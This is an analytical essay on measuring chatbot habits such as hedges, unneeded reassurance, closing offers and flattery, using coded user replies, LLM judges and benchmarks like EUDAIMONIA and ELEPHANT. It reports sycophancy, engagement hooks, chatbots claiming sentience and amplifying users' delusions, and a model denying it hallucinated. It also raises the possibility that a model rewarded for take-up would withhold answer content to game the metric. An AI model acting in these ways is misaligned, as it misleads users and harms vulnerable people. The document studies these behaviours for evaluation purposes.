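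People whose jobs limit what they may say have found less offensive ways to handle those limits. Shaw describes nurses on an Australian child health line who were not supposed to give the medical advice parents asked for. Sometimes they offered a diagnosis and then explained where a nurse's expertise ended. They also deferred to the parent's own authority, or treated a medical question as one about parenting or child development, which they were free to discuss. Explaining the limits of a nurse's job implies nothing about the caller, whereas GPT-5.2 based its limit on what the user might be planning.

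### A test for hedges

Hedges are less personal than reassurances and disclaimers, but they can also suggest that the user can't handle a direct answer. Some hedges are essential, though. For example, a forecast of a 60% chance of rain is more useful than a confident forecast of sunshine.

A hedge that expresses real uncertainty helps the user judge how far to trust a claim, but some hedges only protect the speaker by making the claim harder to prove wrong. "It can depend on several factors", from the Denver example, is true of nearly everything, so it could never turn out to be a mistake. This protection may benefit the company more than the model, which has no reputation or savings to lose, but a transcript won't show whether anyone intended it.

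An analyst can tell the two apart by checking whether the hedge states what is uncertain and what would settle it. The table applies this test to four hedges from answers discussed so far.

| Hedge | What is uncertain | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "It can depend on several factors" (Denver) | Not named | Not named |
| The simple formula "becomes very wrong" over long distances "because drag dominates" (archery, GPT-5.2) | The arrow's range | A calculation that includes air resistance |
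| "Not usually because there's something wrong with them" (dating, GPT-5.3) | Whether this user is an exception | Not named |
| "It may be worth double-checking the budget figures" (grant application) | Nothing, since the total is wrong | Adding up three numbers |

GPT-5.2's warning about drag easily passes, although the same answer contains the disclaimer. GPT-5.3's warning is even better because it includes the size of the error. It gives a figure of 845 metres without air resistance, then adds that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 metres. That caveat is worth including because it cuts the answer by more than half.

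A hedge can mislead as well as waste time. In the grant example, "may be worth double-checking" made a definite mistake sound like a remote possibility.

Some hedges fail the test without being self-protective. Writing tutors say "you might" when they suggest a change, and research that Shaw cites interprets this as leaving the student in control of the work. A tutor who says "You might cut the second paragraph" is recognising that the essay belongs to the student, not expressing doubt about a fact. The hedge is harmless if the student could reasonably leave the paragraph in.

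A hedge can name an uncertainty and a way to settle it and still be useless. "Consult a lawyer, since the law varies by state" does both, but a model could attach it to any legal question. A specific version is useful: "In some states your landlord has 14 days to return the deposit and in others 30. Which state are you in?" Some uncertainty can't be settled. Nobody can tell whether a user will find love in New York, for example, and a model that is asked should say so once, plainly.

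### When comfort and caution are worth having

Some users need reassurance and disclaimers, so the simplest remedy, banning them altogether, would not suit everyone. Shaw describes an experiment by Daena Goldsmith in which people rated remarks to someone nervous about giving a presentation. They thought "Don't worry" was among the remarks that showed regard for the person, but they rated "It's not a big deal" and "I can't believe you are nervous" poorly. The nervousness in this experiment was real and known to both sides, unlike in the Denver exchange.

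A stricter rule, allowing comfort only when the user has expressed distress, is a sensible default but misses people who hide it. In *Giving offspring a healthy start*, a study of parents' experiences of health advice, some parents believed that nobody had asked about their habits because they looked healthy. Others found the advice preachy, and it made some of them feel like hiding their concerns. A model that never asks will similarly overlook some people in trouble, and moralising may discourage users from disclosing their problems.

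A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a share p of the people who send a certain message are distressed, a reassuring line does each of them an amount of good h, and it costs everyone else an amount of irritation c. The line does more good than harm if

p × h > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as p > c / (c + h). If the good is 20 times the irritation, the line is worth including once more than about 1 in 21 senders, or 4.8%, are distressed. Hardly anyone who asks about boiling water is, so reassurance fails there. A message that mentions crying all night passes with ease. The dating question might fall on either side, and a developer who refuses to add any comfort to it is betting that few of the people who ask it are unhappy.

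The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the line helps distressed people. "You're not broken" may not help a lonely person if it gives them a new word for what they fear. Better wording can also lower c to almost zero. For example, "It's a hard city to date in" is kind to an unhappy person, and anyone else can read it as information.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous questions. Harm to a third person can be so much worse than irritation that caution is justified even when very few users intend harm, and a model that dropped every warning to spare people's feelings would sometimes help one of those few. But the caution has to reduce the harm, and GPT-5.2's preamble hardly did, because the model went on to give the formulas. A model should decline a request that is too dangerous to answer. When it does answer, a warning is useful if it concerns a hazard that an honest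 user would also want to avoid.

### Rewriting the answers

The dating question, with no other sign of distress, could get this opening, which keeps the reasons that both models gave:

"San Francisco is a hard city to date in. Many people work very long hours or expect to move away within a few years, so they put off anything serious, and the apps make it easy to keep looking."

Now suppose the user had added, "I'm starting to think there's something wrong with me." The denial belongs in the answer, because the user has raised the possibility, and it should come with a reason:

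"Not having met someone there doesn't mean there's something wrong with you. Many people in San Francisco are too busy or too unsettled for a relationship, so plenty of others stay single without wanting to. Has something happened recently that made you think it was you?"

The question at the end follows the health visitors' more careful approach and lets the user choose whether to talk about a trouble or ask for advice.

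The model can usually drop "Take a breath" without putting anything in its place. If a user writes in capitals that their website has crashed 20 minutes before a demonstration, the model can respond to the urgency with a quick answer: "I'd go back to the last version that worked. That's faster than finding the fault, which we can do after your demonstration."

For the archer, the warning can move from the user's motives to the ground:

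"Yes. An arrow that leaves the bow at 91 metres per second would travel about 845 metres without air resistance, but more like 200 to 350 in practice. If you give me its speed and weight, I can work out a closer figure. At that distance you may not see where it lands, so the ground needs to be clear well beyond it."

If the user had written that they wanted to hit a neighbour, the model should answer, "I won't help you shoot at anyone." That reply accuses the user of something they actually said.

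The Denver answer needs only "About 95 °C."

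## Checking the analysis against users' next messages

An analyst may decide that a chatbot that said "don't worry" was wrong to treat the user as worried, but the user might not have seen it that way. The user's next message may show whether the analyst is right, but a single reply could come from an unusually touchy person. Chat logs contain thousands of replies, so the analyst can count how often users respond in a way that fits the diagnosis.

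The analyst should make a prediction before looking at the replies. For example, someone who has applied the five-step test for offers can predict that users will accept passing offers more often than failing ones. If users accept both equally often, the test has not identified the offers they want.

### Coding the next message

Six codes cover most of what users do after an offer, a compliment or a reassurance. The examples in the table are invented.

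| Code | After a closing offer | After a compliment | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it up | "Yes, write the guide" | "Thanks, I worked hard on it" | "Thanks, I was panicking" |
| Declines | "No, that's all" | "It's not that good" | "It is a big deal, though" |
| Ignores | Asks about something else | Asks about something else | Asks about something else |
| Corrects the assumption | "I'm not cooking, I'm testing a thermometer" | "I didn't write it, my boss did" | "I'm not worried" |
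| Complains | "Stop asking me that" | "Stop flattering me" | "Don't talk to me like a child" |
| Leaves | Sends nothing more | Sends nothing more | Sends nothing more |

A user who declines a reassurance by replying "It is a big deal, though" was worried and needed better comfort. One who corrects it by replying "I'm not worried" needed no comfort, which shows that the model misjudged them.

As with complaints, two coders should work independently from the full exchange. They also need rules for awkward cases. "No, and stop asking" should get two codes. If the Denver user ignores the offer of a cooking guide but asks how long to boil pasta there, the offer may have prompted the question. Coders can handle such cases by counting a message as taking up the offer only if what was offered would answer it.

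Okada used next messages to identify questions that users asked as a test. One user asked about a term in occupational psychology and then replied "that's pretty good", as an examiner would. But polite words can mislead a coder who counts thanks as satisfaction. Another user spent most of a conversation looking for a nervous-sounding word like "tittered", never found one, and finished with "ah well. thank you".

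Leaving the chat is the hardest response to interpret. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) examines how people respond to ChatGPT's mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. One user asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. ChatGPT wrongly said it was about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case, got the same mistake and left without comment. Twenty-nine seconds later, somebody at the same internet address started a new chat with the same request. A coder who saw only the first chat might conclude that the user had left satisfied, so coders should check whether the user started another chat soon afterwards.

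Erdal also tried two ways of finding users who objected repeatedly to an error. Searching for messages that began with words like "no" or "actually", or had "wrong" or "incorrect" in the first sentence, found four suitable conversations. Searching for two apologies in a row from ChatGPT produced 161 matches, of which 19 were suitable. Searches like these are good for collecting examples, but measuring how common objections are requires a random sample, because the searches miss everyone who objected in other words or said nothing.

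### A sample of 200 closing offers

Suppose an analyst draws 200 closing offers at random from a company's logs, taking no more than one from each user so that heavy users don't dominate. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| Next message | Number | Share of all 200 offers | Share of the 130 users who wrote again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it up | 36 | 18% | 28% |
| Declines | 6 | 3% | 5% |
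| Ignores | 78 | 39% | 60% |
| Corrects the assumption | 4 | 2% | 3% |
| Complains | 6 | 3% | 5% |
| Leaves | 70 | 35% | – |

The take-up rate depends on which users the analyst counts. It is 18% of all 200 users who received the offer, 28% of those who wrote again, and 69% of the 52 who responded to the offer itself by accepting, declining, correcting or complaining. A company defending its closing offers could truthfully say that most users who respond to them accept. The 18% is the fairest figure for judging the habit because it includes everyone to whom the model made the offer.

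A sample of 200 gives only rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 24% for take-up and about 1% to 6% for complaints. With so few complaints, the analyst would need a much larger sample to tell whether a revised model had halved the complaint rate.

### Did the offer belong in the first answer?

Even an accurate take-up rate doesn't show whether users accepted an offer because it was a useful extra or because the answer was incomplete. In the baseball example, a user who accepted GPT-5.2's offer would only have received the rest of their answer.

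The analyst can separate the two reasons by asking coders whether the offered content belonged in the first answer. The coders see the user's question, the answer and the offer, but not the next message, because knowing that a user said yes could make the content seem more necessary. For specialised topics, the coders should know the subject. Teasers don't reveal what is on offer, so the analyst can rerun the conversation, reply "yes" and show the coders what the model produces.

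Suppose the coders decide that 50 of the 200 offers contained something that belonged in the answer:

| What the model offered | Offers | Accepted | Take-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that belonged in the answer | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| An optional extra | 150 | 14 | 9% |
| All offers | 200 | 36 | 18% |

Most users who accepted an offer now seem to have been asking for the rest of an answer that should have been complete already. Another 28 users got an incomplete answer and didn't accept the offer, so some of them probably went without something they needed. Only 14 of the 200 offers were for a real extra that the user accepted.

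If the developer fixed the incomplete answers and the model kept making only the optional offers, take-up would fall from 18% to about 9%, even though the answers had improved. More worryingly, if developers rewarded a model for take-up, it could raise its score by leaving more out of its answers.

The check doesn't show whether users were glad they accepted. The TechRadar writer who spent half an hour reading about famous heart patients would count as having accepted an optional extra. Reading a few more messages may show whether the user did anything with what they received, but users seldom mention regret in the chat.

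### Longer conversations in cases of delusion

Some researchers measure how long a conversation continues after a particular kind of message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) does this with the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. All 19 users' logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as the belief that the user had discovered how to travel faster than light. One user died by suicide.

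The researchers had a language model label the messages using 28 codes, including romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient. For each code, they fitted this regression to the individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × fraction of conversation completed + error

"Code" is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if it doesn't. exp(β₁) estimates how many times longer the rest of the conversation is after a labelled message than after an unlabelled one at the same relative position. For messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, exp(β₁) was more than 2. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, claimed abilities it didn't have, or told users that their ideas had great significance.

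The regression mainly shows that the labelled messages occurred in longer conversations. It can't show that they kept people talking. If two messages are at the same relative position in their conversations, more messages can follow one of them only if its conversation is longer. For example, halfway through any conversation, half the messages remain.

A user might exchange 1,000 messages in a romantic role-play and 10 about a tax form. Halfway through each conversation, 500 messages remain in the role-play and 5 in the tax conversation. Romantic messages would seem to make a conversation last 100 times as long, even if none of them persuaded the user to stay. The user may have wanted a long role-play and a short answer about tax.

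The chatbot was also partly responding to the user. Moore and colleagues found that it was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user had done so. The user and the chatbot may well influence each other, but the regression can't separate the two effects.

The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether the same messages are just as common in the long conversations of people who come to no harm. They describe their results as correlations and call for research that could establish causes.

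Some of the labels are also doubtful. When human raters checked the language model's labels, most agreed with it on only 4 of the 13 messages it had labelled as claims of great significance. Most agreed on 11 of the 12 messages it had labelled as romantic interest from the chatbot, so that result is more reliable. None of the 28 codes covers closing offers, so the study provides no evidence that such offers prolong conversations.

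### Questions that invite curiosity

Comparing similar messages avoids some of these problems. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of question that chatbots ask. Curiosity-oriented questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?", invite the user to explain, reflect or explore. The others ask for missing details, settle the format or keep the conversation going ("Would you like me to continue?").

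The researchers took conversations from four public datasets and paired each curiosity-oriented question with another question from the same family of models on the same broad topic. Among the possible matches, they chose the closest on features such as the length of the user's previous message and how far the conversation had got. They then used a language model to classify whether the user's next message expressed curiosity. The table shows the difference between the two groups in how often users expressed curiosity. It also gives a separate estimate of the difference in the length of users' next messages, made after further statistical adjustment.

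| Dataset | Next messages expressing curiosity | Length of next message |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | +13.7 percentage points | +3.3 words |
| WildChat | +12.1 percentage points | +11.3 words |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | +9.5 percentage points | +5.9 words |
| OASST1 | +1.5 percentage points | −0.2 words |

Unlike the other datasets, OASST1 has assistant messages written by people, and it supplied only 468 pairs. Users weren't consistently more likely to ask questions of their own. The likelihood was slightly higher in WildChat and slightly lower in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

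The matching left large differences between the groups. In WildChat, the answers with curiosity-oriented questions were 0.8 standard deviations longer than their matches. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the answers were about equally long, but the users' previous messages were 0.5 standard deviations longer. Users who write long, thoughtful messages may prompt the chatbot to ask more searching questions, and they would probably have kept writing thoughtfully anyway. Consistent with this, the biggest differences in the wording of the next message came from users who had already been the most inquisitive.

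Some of the extra length may come from the questions themselves, since "What else might explain this?" takes at least a sentence to answer and "What format should I use?" takes only two words. The effect also didn't clearly last. When the researchers followed a separate sample over five later messages, the group that had received curiosity-oriented questions showed slightly less curiosity at first and slightly more by the fifth message, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

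Borah and colleagues compared questions only with other questions, so these results don't show whether a model should end an answer with a question at all. In a separate study, they asked 50 people to choose between a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question. Participants most often preferred the direct answer, but they were more likely to say that the curiosity-oriented question would make them want to continue. So a question can keep people talking even when they would rather have had an answer. But the questions in this study replaced the answer, and people might object less to a question that follows a complete answer.

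### Do people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person?

In conversations between people, the next turn is evidence of how someone took the previous one because people expect responses from each other. This evidence is much weaker if users don't feel obliged to respond to a chatbot.

Okada's transcripts suggest that many do feel something like it. The study collected 58 conversations from 45 people who used chatbots but had no expertise in them. Many of the conversations began and ended with greetings. Users thanked the chatbot, and some wrote "no worries" when it apologised. In 13 conversations, they checked whether it could do something before asking it to, as in "Do you know anything about knitting?" People do this with each other so that the other person doesn't have to refuse a request.

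Such courtesies were rare in 58 conversations that Okada drew from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Only two contained a greeting, and users typically didn't say thank you. The site attracts hobbyists and researchers, who may not expect a program to care. They were also there to judge the models, which discourages small talk. Okada's own participants knew that the researcher would read their conversations, and some were friends or relatives, so they may have been more polite than usual.

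Erdal's users could be considerate and dismissive in the same conversation. One tactfully corrected a mistake about an asteroid by asking "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" When ChatGPT denied having hallucinated (made something up), the user hedged twice in replying "i think you may have hallucinated". But after ChatGPT gave the description the user had asked for, the user left without replying. Another user doubted a quotation from an ancient Greek author and asked ChatGPT for the full text of a passage they could already see on a website. ChatGPT got the passage wrong, and the user left without pointing out the error.

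Erdal analysed six conversations in detail. They came from a set of 24 chosen because the trouble in them persisted, so they can't show how common either kind of behaviour is. There is little other research. A review that Erdal cites covered more than fifty conversation-analytic studies of people using AI, but only two were about chatbots, and neither used a large language model.

Users also adapt their replies to what they think a machine can handle. Erdal describes a study in which older people answered a spoken health questionnaire from a Pepper robot. One person answered "a ten" and got no response, then said "ten", which the robot registered as "naught". When the robot repeated the question, the person said "nine". They meant ten but gave the answer they thought would work. A chatbot user who types "yes" to an offer may likewise have found that this is the quickest way to get the rest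 of an answer.

This affects how to read the six codes. In the invented sample, 148 of the 200 users ignored the offer or left. Such responses to a friend's offer would suggest that something was wrong, but silence towards a chatbot has no social consequences, so these users may have been content or irritated, or may not have read the last line.

Explicit corrections are much better evidence, but users have more reason to correct some mistakes than others. If a chatbot is describing the wrong asteroid, its next answer will probably be wrong too, so the user has good reason to correct it. A user who isn't worried gains very little by objecting to "don't worry", because they already have their answer. Logs will therefore contain few such objections even if the phrase annoys many people. To find out what users who don't object think, researchers have to ask them, or run a randomised experiment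 in which only some users see the phrase.

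## Counting how often a model makes the move

The 200 closing offers in the last section all came from answers that contained one, so they can't show how many answers end without an offer. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a developer needs the rate per opportunity, which is the number of answers in which the model made the move divided by the number in which it could have made it. Measuring it takes six steps:

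1. Define the move, with examples of what doesn't count.
2. Choose the prompts.
3. Decide which answers gave the model an opportunity.
4. Label the answers.
5. Check the labels against people's judgement.
6. Report the rate with an interval.

### The move, the prompts and the opportunity

The instruction "Count the offers" is too vague, because two labellers will disagree about whether "Which city are you in?" counts as one. A workable definition might be "The answer ends with an unsolicited offer. Necessary clarifying questions don't count. Teasers count, and get a second label."

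A model can end nearly any answer with an offer of more help, but it can praise a user's draft only when the user has sent one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers respond to a draft, and the model praises the draft in 60 of those. It then praises drafts in 6% of all answers, but in 60% of the answers where it could. If users send twice as many drafts next month, the 6% figure will roughly double even though the model hasn't changed.

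Two rates describe reassurance better than one. A model that comforts 80% of users who express distress and 2% of everyone else is doing well, but an average would hide that. Labellers should decide which messages express distress before they see the answers, because reading "don't worry" can make a user seem more worried than they were.

A random sample of real conversations shows how often users encounter the move. Researchers outside the chatbot's developer usually have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, whose users and topics may differ from those of a current product. If a move is rare, researchers can write prompts designed to provoke it. Anthropic does this with a tool called Bloom, which scores each test conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score above a threshold. It is useful for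 comparing models, but it depends on the threshold and doesn't measure how often ordinary users see the behaviour.

### Labelling the answers

A text search takes little computing power and works well for set phrases such as "Great question!" People are better at deciding whether praise was deserved, but they are slow. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to label another model's answers, can apply a written definition to tens of thousands of answers.

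Developers who use a judge should have two people label a few hundred of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. Simple agreement can be misleading when a move is rare. If 5% of answers contain a reassurance, a judge that labels every answer "no" agrees with people 95% of the time and finds nothing. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

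The useless judge scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes two further precautions: running the judge repeatedly to see how much its verdicts vary, and having experts review them.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of answers containing the move that it flags. Its specificity is the share of answers without the move that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

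true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of answers for unneeded reassurance. The estimated true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or about 6%. In 1,000 answers, about 59 contain unneeded reassurance. The judge correctly flags about 53 of these and wrongly flags about 47 of the other 941, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

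If the same judge had flagged only 4%, the formula would give a negative rate, because a judge with this specificity should flag about 5% of answers even when none contains the move. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that compares reviews of scientific papers, and sets negative estimates to zero. A developer who gets a negative estimate needs a better judge.

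Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If they come from people's labels on 100 answers with the move and 100 without, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 10% for this example. With labels on 1,000 answers without the move, the interval narrows to about 3% to 9%. When a move is rare, labeling more answers without it helps most, because false alarms cause most of the uncertainty.

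To compare two versions of a model, people need to label answers from both, because the judge may err differently on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared correction can mislead in that case. Suppose the judge flags 7% of the revised model's answers. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, the true rate has fallen from about 6% to 2.4%. But if the revised model writes more plainly and the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.98, the true rate is 5.7%, almost unchanged.

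### Deciding whether the rate has fallen

Suppose people find closing offers in 120 of 400 answers from the old model and 84 of 400 from the new one. The rate has fallen from 30% to 21%, a difference of 9 percentage points. The 95% interval is

difference ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

which gives 9 ± 6, or about 3 to 15 points. The habit has probably become less common, but the data can't show whether it has shrunk by a tenth or by half.

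The formula treats the answers as independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so ten answers to each of 40 prompts contain less information than one answer to each of 400. The usual remedy is to draw a new set of whole prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the rate, then do this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with whole papers, because each paper supplies several comparisons.

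A handful of prompts shows very little. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) compares answers to five sales scenarios with and without an instruction to act as a seller. Two answers proposed a next step, such as starting a trial, without the instruction, and all five did with it. The instruction changed the result in only three scenarios. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

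### EUDAIMONIA

The most detailed recent count comes from Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark, *EUDAIMONIA*, covers nine behaviours that they think chatbots should avoid by default. One is "flattery tone", which means giving users unsolicited praise, flattery or compliments. Another is "engagement hooks", tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for.

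Under the judge's instructions, flattery includes both calling an ordinary statement brilliant and giving way when a user pushes back without new evidence, so the label mixes praise with agreement. The instructions list eight patterns for engagement hooks, including cliffhangers, "I'm always here for you" and "Try it and let me know!" A plain offer such as "Would you like me to put together a guide?" isn't on the list, although a judge could count it under the general definition. The rate for engagement hooks therefore doesn't measure how often a model closes with an offer.

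Huang and colleagues started with 3.2 million WildChat prompts. They kept English small talk and personal conversation, and used three increasingly capable models to find opening messages where ChatGPT's reply showed one of the behaviours. After removing duplicates, they had 322 messages. They then had models rewrite other WildChat messages to make the behaviours more likely, which added 647, for a total of 969.

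Three older models answered each message, and any behaviour the judge found in their answers became a "check" for that message. Together with the behaviours already found, this made 3,147 checks, about three per message. At least one older model had already failed each check. The results measure how often other models fail the same checks, which is likely to be much more often than they fail in ordinary use. The filter discarded factual questions, so it would have excluded the Denver question.

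The researchers tested 26 models from six companies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. They also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, described below. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Checks failed, opening messages | Checks failed, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
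| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% | not tested |

Grok-3 had the highest rate, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest. Across all the models, the failure rate for flattery was 54%. The only behaviours with higher rates, both 63%, were failing to disclose being an AI and acting as a replacement for human relationships.

The measured rate of engagement hooks depends heavily on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged them in 49.3% of the responses it checked, while GPT-5.4 flagged them in 79.3% of the same responses. To see which judge agreed more with people, the researchers had pairs of people label 20 responses for each behaviour.

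| Behaviour | Two people agreed | Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people | GPT-5.4 agreed with people | Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery tone | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Engagement hooks | 95% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| All nine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 79.4% |

These figures are rough, with only 20 responses per behaviour, but they favour the lower estimate for engagement hooks. The 54% for flattery is uncertain because the judge disagreed with people on 30% of comparisons, and the agreement figures don't show whether it flagged too many responses or too few.

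The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates. When the researchers scored the same responses with all three judges, the rankings were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.96. Someone comparing models can therefore use any of the three judges, as long as they use the same one throughout.

Extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, barely changed the overall failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of checks without it and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it, depending on how much thinking the researchers allowed. Its rate for engagement hooks fell from 36.3% without thinking to 34.1% with the largest allowance. The experiment covered only one model, but it gives no reason to expect that more thinking will rid a model of a habit.

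Small changes in wording mattered more. The researchers reworded 18 messages without changing their meaning and compared the verdicts on the answers to the old and new versions. For engagement hooks, 14 of 36 verdicts changed, compared with 4 of 36 for flattery. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Either way, one answer to one prompt is weak evidence that a model has the habit.

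The 229 longer conversations also came from WildChat. Each had two to five user messages, and ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one was not. Each model replied to every user message, but the conversation history contained ChatGPT's original replies instead of the model's own. A model failed a check if any of its replies failed, so it had more chances to fail than with an opening message.

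That can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so much worse while GPT-4o did slightly better. In these conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 74% of the flattery checks and GPT-4o 45%. A developer who tested only opening messages would have wrongly expected Claude Opus 4.6 to fail fewer checks than GPT-4o in longer chats.

### Earlier benchmarks and a stricter measure of praise

*ELEPHANT*, a 2025 benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, uses posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. One of its tests presents the same conflict from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not wrong, so at least one answer was mistaken regardless of the forum's verdict.

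DarkBench, by Esben Kran and colleagues, tests for dark patterns, including sycophancy. Huang and colleagues criticise it for relying largely on synthetic prompts, which may not reflect how people write to chatbots. Their own benchmark starts from messages people typed to a chatbot, and they specify in advance which behaviours count as failures and why.

*ELEPHANT* measures whether a model validates users, softens criticism, accepts their account of a situation or takes their side. None of these is the same as praise, since a model can call a plan brilliant and still advise against it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore measured praise separately, and counted only the part that the user hadn't earned:

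excess praise = the larger of 0 and (praise given − praise warranted)

A judge scores the praise in each sentence. How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is and how good one would expect that user's work to be. "Great job working through the problem!" is fine for a five-year-old who has solved a sum, but excessive for an engineer. The researchers knew how good most contributions were because they took the tasks from tests with answer keys or marking schemes.

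Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 answers as excessive or not, then used some of the labels to tune the measure and others to test it. Given one excessive answer and one acceptable answer, the measure scored the excessive one higher 92% of the time. The figure was 76% for *ELEPHANT*'s measures and 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a general judge. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because it was tuned on labels from the same two people who labelled the test answers.

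By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

### Apps, hidden instructions and memory

Most researchers send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which connects software directly to a model, but most users open an app, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether the difference matters by giving four chatbots the same *ELEPHANT* prompts through the API and the app. The table shows the largest increases and the one large decrease.

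| Chatbot and behaviour | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 softens criticism | 33.1% | 64.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 accepts the user's account | 62.8% | 92.7% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 tells both sides they aren't at fault | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash tells both sides they aren't at fault | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The first two rows rely on GPT-4o as a judge, and it overcounted. In a sample of 100 answers, it labeled 53% as accepting the user's account, while two people labeled 31% and 36% that way. The last two rows need no judge because the chatbots had to give a one-word verdict on each side of the conflict. So the app and API versions of these models do differ, but a developer can't assume that the app is always worse. The study can't show which feature of the apps caused the difference.

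Products also change during a study. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers, so they had to set their program to select the older model. Any reported rate should come with the model version, the dates and how the model was accessed.

What a chatbot remembers about a user can affect the count as much as which app is tested. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile of the student like those chatbots store as memory. The researchers counted how often a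 model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

The profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30%), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%) and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 73%). GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The researchers suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise the answer may have had more influence than the facts about the student.

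Even irrelevant text made some models more agreeable. When the researchers replaced a student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length, the rate rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain told MIT News that length may sometimes matter more than content (Zewe, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). A test that starts every prompt in an empty chat could therefore miss much of what a regular user sees.

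### Counts that mislead

Phrase lists miss moves that the model has reworded. Suppose a list containing "Would you like me to" and "If you want, I can" matches 120 of 400 answers from the old model and 40 of 400 from the new one. The new model may have switched to "Happy to turn this into a checklist". The developer can find out by reading a random 100 of the new model's 360 unmatched answers. If 30 of them contain an offer, then about 148 of the new model's 400 answers contain one, more than the 120 that the list found in the old model's.

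An LLM judge may share the habit it is supposed to detect. If the judge and the model it is grading were trained on similar preference data, the judge could fail to flag phrases like "What a thoughtful question". Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was about 4 points more lenient than GPT-5.4 towards other Claude Opus models, after accounting for the judges' general strictness. Using a judge from another company reduces this bias, but models from different companies can still miss the same cases. On flattery, the three judges agreed with one another more (kappas of 0.68 to 0.82) than they agreed with people (0.33 to 0.44).

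How often a model makes the move depends on the kind of prompt. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about moral problems but in only 0.3% of its answers about chemistry, a much wider gap than the one between the four models' overall rates. A developer should report the rate for each kind of prompt and weight the average by how often users send each kind. If 5% of conversations were like the moral problems and the rest were like the chemistry questions, Sonnet 4.6 would praise excessively in about 2.4% of its answers.

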